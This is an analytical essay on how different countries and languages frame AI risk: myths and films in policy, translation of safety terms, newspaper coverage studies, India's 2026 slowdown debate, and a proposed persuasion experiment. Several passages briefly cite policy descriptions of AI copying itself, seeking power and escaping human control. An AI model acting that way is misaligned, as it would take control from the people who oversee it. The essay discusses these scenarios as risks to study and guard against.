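In February 2023, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released one of China's first public rivals to ChatGPT and named it MOSS, after the murderous computer in *The Wandering Earth II*, a film released a month earlier. So many people tried the chatbot that its site went down within a day. The researchers evidently didn't think the name would put people off. It is only decoration, and it shows that engineers can enjoy a story about a machine uprising without taking it as a warning.

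Chinese official documents discuss loss of control over AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, mentions the danger that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from humans. This scenario resembles the plot of *The Terminator*, especially the part about self-awareness.

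The framework's wording more likely came from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The statement listed red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and seeking power. Several of the Chinese signatories advise the government, so they could have influenced officials more directly than films could. The framework doesn't mention a film, a novel or the Beijing statement, so its wording alone can't show where the ideas came from.

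A resemblance between a novel and a policy is poor evidence that the novel influenced the policy. In Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), which Nummi summarizes, China has become a superpower by obeying Amando, an AI that plans everyone's life and looks after their happiness. The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI calls for an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment" and systems that detect changes in the public's mood. The two could be similar without any influence, because governments that want social stability had reasons to monitor people long before Han wrote, and Han may have noticed where his country was heading.

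### Sutras, printing presses and Wakanda

Indian leaders have drawn on epics and scripture more freely than the leaders of most other countries. In 2014, Narendra Modi told doctors in Mumbai that he saw the god Ganesha, who has an elephant's head on a human body, as a sign that ancient India had plastic surgery. He also cited the birth of Karna, a hero of the *Mahabharata*, as a sign of early genetic science. India organized a global AI summit in February 2026 around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or working groups, one of which dealt with safe and trusted AI.

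The vocabulary gave an international event an Indian identity, but it was decorative, because the topics would have suited a summit elsewhere. The use of myth was also selective. The government didn't use the story of Bhasmasura, in which a god grants a power he can't take back, though it would have suited the group on safety. The stories that Modi used in 2014 are about Indian achievement, and a minister who wants investment has little reason to tell stories about the gods' mistakes.

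In the Gulf, the most repeated story comes from history. Omar Al Olama, whom the United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, often warns against strict regulation by recalling the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press. In his telling, the region led the world in learning until its rulers gave in to calligraphers who feared for their jobs. Historians disagree about whether the ban happened and how much it mattered. The story still works like fiction because it has a villain and a moral, and it makes caution look like the real danger. But the Emirates already wanted an economy that didn't depend on oil, so the story is more likely a justification for the policy than a reason for it.

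Saudi Arabia went further and hired people from the film industry to help design Neom, its planned city, including a concept artist from Marvel's *Guardians of the Galaxy*. Science fiction may have influenced how parts of Neom were meant to look. But it was Hollywood's science fiction, and nothing suggests that it affected the planners' views on the risks of running a city with AI.

African governments' use of stories in AI policy is poorly documented. Ubuntu comes up in debates about AI ethics, but it is a moral idea rather than a story. The clearest case of fiction in African planning comes from outside AI. In 2020, the singer Akon laid the first stone of a futuristic city in Senegal, which he compared to Wakanda, the high-tech African kingdom in the American film *Black Panther*. The project had the government's support and drew press coverage, but it struggled to find investors. In 2025,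 Senegalese officials said it was over.

### Four governments with one plot

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), a close reading of 14 documents from China, France, Germany and the United States, nearly all from 2016 to 2020, found that the four governments told much the same story about AI. They described it as a revolution that nobody can stop, and warned that other countries were racing ahead and that falling behind would endanger the economy and national security. Because the outcome was still uncertain, they argued, the nation needed its leaders to act. If national stories had a strong influence on policy, countries with different stories should have argued for AI in different ways.

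Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this doesn't quite make sense, because if the revolution were unstoppable, leaders would have little to decide. It works well as rhetoric, since it makes AI look necessary and the government useful.

The countries differ in the future they promise:

| Country | What AI is supposed to bring | What the documents appeal to |
|---|---|---|
| China | Better living standards and social stability | Aging, environmental limits and the need for order |
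| France | Human progress, especially in health and transport | Prometheus, Descartes and the danger of an "Orwellian syndrome" |
| Germany | Stronger manufacturing, with ethical safeguards | Constitutional values such as self-determination |
| United States | Growth and better jobs | Free markets and a history of American invention |

Myth and fiction are most visible in the French documents, in a speech by Emmanuel Macron. The passages Bareis and Katzenbach quote from the Chinese documents base their case on demography and growth. It was a European leader, then, who brought a novelist's dystopia into AI policy, as the old contrast between East and West would lead us to expect, but Macron's policy was to invest heavily in AI.

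The shared plot supports a common objection, that officials quote stories to justify what they have already decided for economic or security reasons. Four governments with very different literatures reached similar conclusions, and competition explains that better than culture does. Japan's digital minister, for example, recently used a dominance narrative when he warned that the country could become an "AI colony", as The Standard reports in *Japan could end up an AI colony if it falls behind*. He was defending a bill that would let developers train AI on medical and criminal records without people's consent, and he argued that Japan had to move quickly. His colleague Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, also gives a practical reason for Japan's light regulation. According to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he says it has helped attract six to seven trillion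 yen of investment in data centers.

The objection is right about most of the cases here, but a justification can still matter if it makes a policy easier to pass or an alternative harder to suggest. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once a government has promised a certain future and spent money on it, the promise becomes difficult to abandon. A story could therefore help to make a choice hard to reverse even if it didn't cause that choice. *Staging the Robot*, a study based on 14 months in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain, gives an idea of the harm this can do. It finds that the stories Japanese officials, companies and journalists tell about care robots often overlook the people who are supposed to use the robots.

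It is still unclear how much the stories in national strategies change the policies. In a 2019 interview with HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Katzenbach said the effect was hard to evaluate at that point. The strategies come with budgets, but the same economic worries may have led to both the budgets and the stories. A national strategy may also be a poor guide to what a country's elites believe. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from government, industry, universities, the media and civil society in China, Germany and the United States, and found that they disagreed about AI's future within each country as well as between countries.

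A decision against a government's own interests would be a much better test. If records showed that officials gave up money or military advantage because of a danger they knew from a story, economic motives couldn't explain the choice. None of the governments discussed here has done that. Reagan's directive doesn't qualify, since protecting military computers was plainly in America's interest.

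## How AI risk is explained outside the English-language debate

Many of the best-known warnings about AI are in English, so people elsewhere often come across them in translation or in a local journalist's retelling. The words, comparisons and examples that translators and journalists choose can change which danger a reader has in mind.

### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means preventing harm in general, while "security" means protection against an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) defines safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security as keeping threats in the surroundings from harming the system.

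One of Zhao's examples is a self-driving car whose makers say they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security problem defeats the makers' safety claim. Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", so the name of the research field "security-informed safety" comes out as something like "safety-informed safety". If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, not how the makers protect the updates.

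Zhao wants engineers to call security *anbao*, a word that suggests guards and protection, but he would keep the official names of laws and standards. He concedes that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, but neither did "firewall" at first.

The example is plausible, but Zhao doesn't measure whether Chinese engineers make this mistake more often than others, and he accepts that they know the difference. Some Western languages also use one word for safety and security, such as German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes English as one of the few languages that separate them. Even so, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which the Center feared would narrow the institute's work.

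The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which may cause trouble in diplomacy. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, translates it as "safety" in "AI safety governance" but as "security" when it refers to equal emphasis on "development and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals are central to the official view of AI safety, and that freer societies would consider parts of that view unsafe. So when Chinese and British officials both endorse "AI safety", the Chinese officials may also mean controlling what chatbots say about the Party.

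When Chinese technical experts and policy advisers talk about AI risks, they may also mean loss of control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, is a comprehensive account of how they understand these risks. Its principles include preventing *shikong* ("loss of control"), an everyday word that people also use for a skidding car.

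### Alignment and existential risk

"Alignment" and "existential risk" are harder to translate because they are technical terms even in English. These are common translations, though others exist:

| Language | Safety | Security | Alignment | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *anquan* | *anquan* | *duiqi*, "lining up" | *shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk" |
| Japanese | *anzen*, or the loanword *sēfuti* | The loanword *sekyuriti* | The loanword *araimento* | *sonbō risuku*, "survive-or-perish risk" |
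| Hindi | *suraksha* | *suraksha* | The English word, or *sanrekhan* | *astitva ka sankat*, "crisis of existence" |
| Arabic | *salama* | *amn* | *muwa'ama*, "bringing into accord" | *khatar wujudi*, "existential danger" |

A loanword for "alignment" keeps the link to the English research but explains little. Japanese drivers know *araimento* as wheel alignment. The Chinese word is easier to understand, but it is also the word-processing command for lining up text, and office workers use it to mean getting colleagues to agree. None of these meanings suggests that a machine might resist correction, but neither does the English word, so not much is lost.

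Translations of "existential risk" can easily lose part of its definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, included disasters that people survive but that permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Translating the term as "survival risk" suggests only extinction. Readers of the Arabic phrase may think of war, because politicians often use "existential" for threats to a state.

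Hindi journalists sometimes choose a more dramatic word. The web address of a column in Prabhasakshi (2026) contains "existential risks", but the Hindi headline uses *mahavinash*, "great destruction". Readers will understand this word immediately, though it too leaves out the disasters that people survive. The column's summary is about misuse. It cites a report by Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, that people linked to Houthi-controlled Yemen had tried to use Claude to develop missile guidance software.

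### What newspapers write about

*AI anxiety?*, by Wang, Downey and Yang, compares AI coverage in nine British, Chinese and Indian newspapers from 2011 to 2022. The researchers used topic modelling, in which a computer groups words that tend to appear in the same articles and researchers decide what each group is about. They found both utopian and dystopian narratives, as other researchers have for earlier technologies. The debates largely reflected each country's existing priorities, hopes and fears.

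If newspapers connect AI to whatever already worries a country, current problems such as unemployment may shape views of AI risk more than old legends do. But topic modelling works from word counts, so it can't easily distinguish an article that predicts a robot uprising from one that mocks the idea. The period studied also ends just after ChatGPT appeared.

A newer study, *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, used categories based on Cave and Dihal's list of hopes and fears to code articles from British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers. British and American coverage was more dystopian, while Chinese and Indian coverage was more utopian and emphasized technological leadership, economic growth and social progress.

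This contrast fits the popular claim about Western fear, but the British and American articles focused on lost jobs and misinformation, not on machines turning against people. Chinese newspapers answer to the Communist Party, which wants China to lead in AI, so their optimism is poor evidence of what Chinese readers think.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) focuses on risks in English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. It uses an AI model to find and classify the harms in the articles, each of which could fall into several categories.

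| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

South African outlets wrote the most about inequality and other social harms, which fits African scholars' concerns about who benefits from AI. But American outlets differed from each other nearly as much as countries did. Social and economic harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 40.2% of those from center-right ones. When right-wing outlets covered AI safety failures, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots. Politics can therefore affect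 which risks people hear about, even among readers who grew up with the same films.

The sample leaves out paywalled articles and everything in Hindi, Tamil, Zulu or Afrikaans. For Latin America, *From industry hype to emerging criticism* (2026) traces that shift across nearly 7,000 articles from four Chilean newspapers between 2008 and 2023. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) compares Spanish- and English-language news. It attributes the differences to local labor markets and regulation, and to the fact that the companies driving the technology are based in the Global North, not to traditional stories.

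Some comparisons appear in many places. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that all compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

### India debates a slowdown

Attendees at the global AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 hardly discussed the dangers of very advanced AI, according to *The Moving and the Still*, published in the American newsletter Hyperdimensional. By September, newspapers across India were writing about those dangers. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, trace the change to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

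On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed.

Indian newspapers explained the warning within days. On 9 September, the Hindi daily Amar Ujala published *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* (2026), an article about Coxon's claims. A day later, the Bengali newspaper Bartaman Patrika (2026) covered the same claims and asked whether an AI attack could leave the world without people in ten years. On 12 September, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) listed five dangers under a headline question about how AI would kill people. It also noted that companies that had talked only about AI's benefits had changed their minds.

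The Hindi newspaper Jagran continued to report warnings from abroad. In October, it reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 33% (Jagran, 2026). In November, another Jagran article, *AI is spiraling out of control* (2026), reported experts' warnings of a crisis in 2027 worse than the Covid pandemic, along with advice to store 14 days of food and water. The comparison needs no explanation in India or most other countries, because people there remember Covid.

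Some Indian experts also warn about AI. In January 2026, the computing pioneer Srinivasan Ramani contributed an essay titled *AI is the surest way to a global catastrophe* to an American research project. But former employees of leading AI companies have first-hand knowledge of the technology, and India has no company at the frontier. Journalists therefore have a good reason to quote Western researchers, whatever fiction and myths their readers know.

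Some writers did use Indian ideas. In *Ahimsa against extinction*, a Business Standard column published on the eve of Gandhi's birthday in 2026, Ajay Kumar writes that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity (*ahimsa* means non-violence). The extinction warning comes from Coxon. Kumar mainly proposes rules that become stricter as AI becomes more capable, modeled on safety requirements for nuclear material and dangerous germs. He could have made the same case without Gandhi, but the reference may help persuade Indian readers that the problem is theirs too.

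The Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu introduced the subject of its editorial *AI slipping out of human control* (2026) with *Teri Baaton Mein Aisa Uljha Jiya*, a 2024 Indian film in which a man falls in love with a robot. But the subject was in the news because of a Western executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the newspaper tagged the editorial with his name.

In late September 2026, Jagran asked in a headline whether AI was a *vardan* or a threat to human civilization. *Vardan*, "boon", is also the word for a gift from a god, such as the power Shiva gives Bhasmasura and can't take back. That story suits the case for slowing down better than a romantic comedy does, yet Bhasmasura doesn't appear in the headlines or openings of any of these articles. The headline may not allude to myth, since "boon or curse?" is a standard topic for school essays about science. Another Indian column, The Hans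 India's *AI Singularity Is GOD*, used an English novel to warn of "a Frankenstein that will neither hate us nor love us".

When writers base an argument on Indian myth and history, rather than just introducing it with them, the argument is often about dependence. Giri (2026) wrote *Bharatiya MANAV, Do Not Be The Sampati For The Icarus Complex!* about the February summit in Delhi. In the *Ramayana*, the vulture Sampati loses his wings while shielding his brother from the sun. Unlike Icarus, Sampati suffers for someone else's recklessness, and Giri uses his story to warn Indians against being harmed by foreign technologists' ambitions.

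Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reports that Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, made a similar point in November. He compared exporting data and importing AI to the colonial trade in which India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. Like the argument about algorithmic colonization in Africa, his comparison supports building AI at home rather than slowing it down. It also supports Sarvam's commercial interests, since the company sells Indian AI.

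The argument against slowing down was mostly practical. An editorial in the Tamil newspaper Dinamani (2026) reported that India's information technology ministry saw no need to delay AI projects, which the ministry said would simplify public services. The editorial responded that people must still be careful with AI. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) argued that India still had to build computing capacity, models and safeguards. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought the spread of AI and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than frontier AI.

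Some editorials warned about dangers of AI other than extinction. Punjabi Jagran's *The Dangers of AI Addiction* (2026) warned about people becoming hooked on AI, and reassured readers that today's systems have no feelings, desires or self-interest. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, whether or not it desires anything.

Samrat X and Sharma thought that AI executives might be exaggerating the danger for business reasons and that AI might kill everyone anyway. The second belief matters more, and it is compatible with the first because a claim made for business reasons can still be true.

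### Chinese arguments about who defines the risk

In the China Daily column *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that countries now compete to define AI risk. In Dong's account, the United States talks about existential risk from "frontier models", which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety "a global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

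Dong accepts that risks can be both constructed by people and real, and still wants technical research and safeguards. But Dong recommends letting different governance models compete instead of seeking one global agreement. That could work for many harms, since one country can learn from another's mistakes. It is much riskier for loss of control over AI, because one country's failure could harm every country.

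Chinese scientists have also warned about AI in their own language. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects their statements, many from speeches that were given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted in English, so the speakers were probably not just performing for foreigners. Chinese readers who follow AI can therefore hear warnings from local experts, whereas much of the Indian coverage relied on Americans.

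*Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), a more recent Chinese column about jobs, appeared in the state newspaper Global Times on 4 December 2026. Investors "short" a company when they bet that its shares will fall, and some Western commentators say AI is shorting India, whose large software industry depends on plentiful skilled labor. Lan thinks the label is not rigorous but points to a real problem. A Chinese writer therefore explained an Indian risk with a term from Western finance, which is hard to fit with the theory that each country understands AI through its own stories.

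### What makes a warning persuasive

None of this coverage shows how readers reacted, and India's poll figures vary too much from year to year to reveal the effect of a few articles. In the most relevant experiment, 1,794 people recruited online from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

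The researchers measured readers' concern about AI before and after reading. Both versions raised it, but the stories about individual victims raised it significantly more. Readers found those stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the difference. The most persuasive story was set in the future and described a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, so a story can persuade readers without describing a real case.

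Everyone read a story, so the experiment can't show how much concern would have risen just from answering the same questions twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and tone, so differences in either are unlikely to explain the result. However, they didn't measure whether readers understood the risk, and a vivid story can leave people worried about the wrong thing.

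The result suggests that a local story might help because readers may find a victim in their own city, with a familiar name, easier to picture than one in California. But that would be an advantage of local settings, not of myths or national traditions, and the participants all came from English-speaking countries. No published trial seems to have tested whether a culturally local story about AI persuades people better than an imported one.

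### The experiment that is missing

Researchers could run such a trial in one country, such as India, by randomly assigning Hindi speakers to read a version of Bhasmasura's story about AI, a Terminator-style story or plain facts. All three texts should describe the same danger. The two stories should also be equally vivid and have similar victims, or the researchers would only be repeating the earlier experiment.

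The number of participants depends on how small an effect they want to detect. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' average concern, divided by the standard deviation. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, *d* has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives:

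*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

| Difference to detect (*d*) | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 4,704 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |

The comparison between the two stories matters most, and it will probably show a smaller difference than comparing either story with plain facts, so the larger sample is safer. These figures assume that the researchers name that comparison as their main test in advance. If they gave all three comparisons equal weight and corrected for the added risk of false positives, they would need about 2,092 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1.

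Even if the Bhasmasura story clearly did better in India, that wouldn't prove familiarity was the reason, because it might simply be a better story. To check, researchers would have to test both stories in a second country where few people know Bhasmasura and see whether the story's advantage shrinks. Comparing two differences takes twice as many people per group as measuring one, so detecting a change of 0.2 would take 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 in total. Researchers should also use several stories of each kind, since one Indian legend can't represent all of them.

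Participants should read and answer in Hindi, to avoid the problem with the four-country survey's English questionnaire. The questions should cover loss of control, misuse, jobs and foreign dependence separately, and ask which policies people support. Researchers should repeat the questions a few weeks later, when the effect of a story that only startled people may have faded. They should also ask participants to explain the danger in their own words. Someone who has read about Bhasmasura might conclude that nobody should hand over a power they can't take back, or that a clever god will intervene in time.
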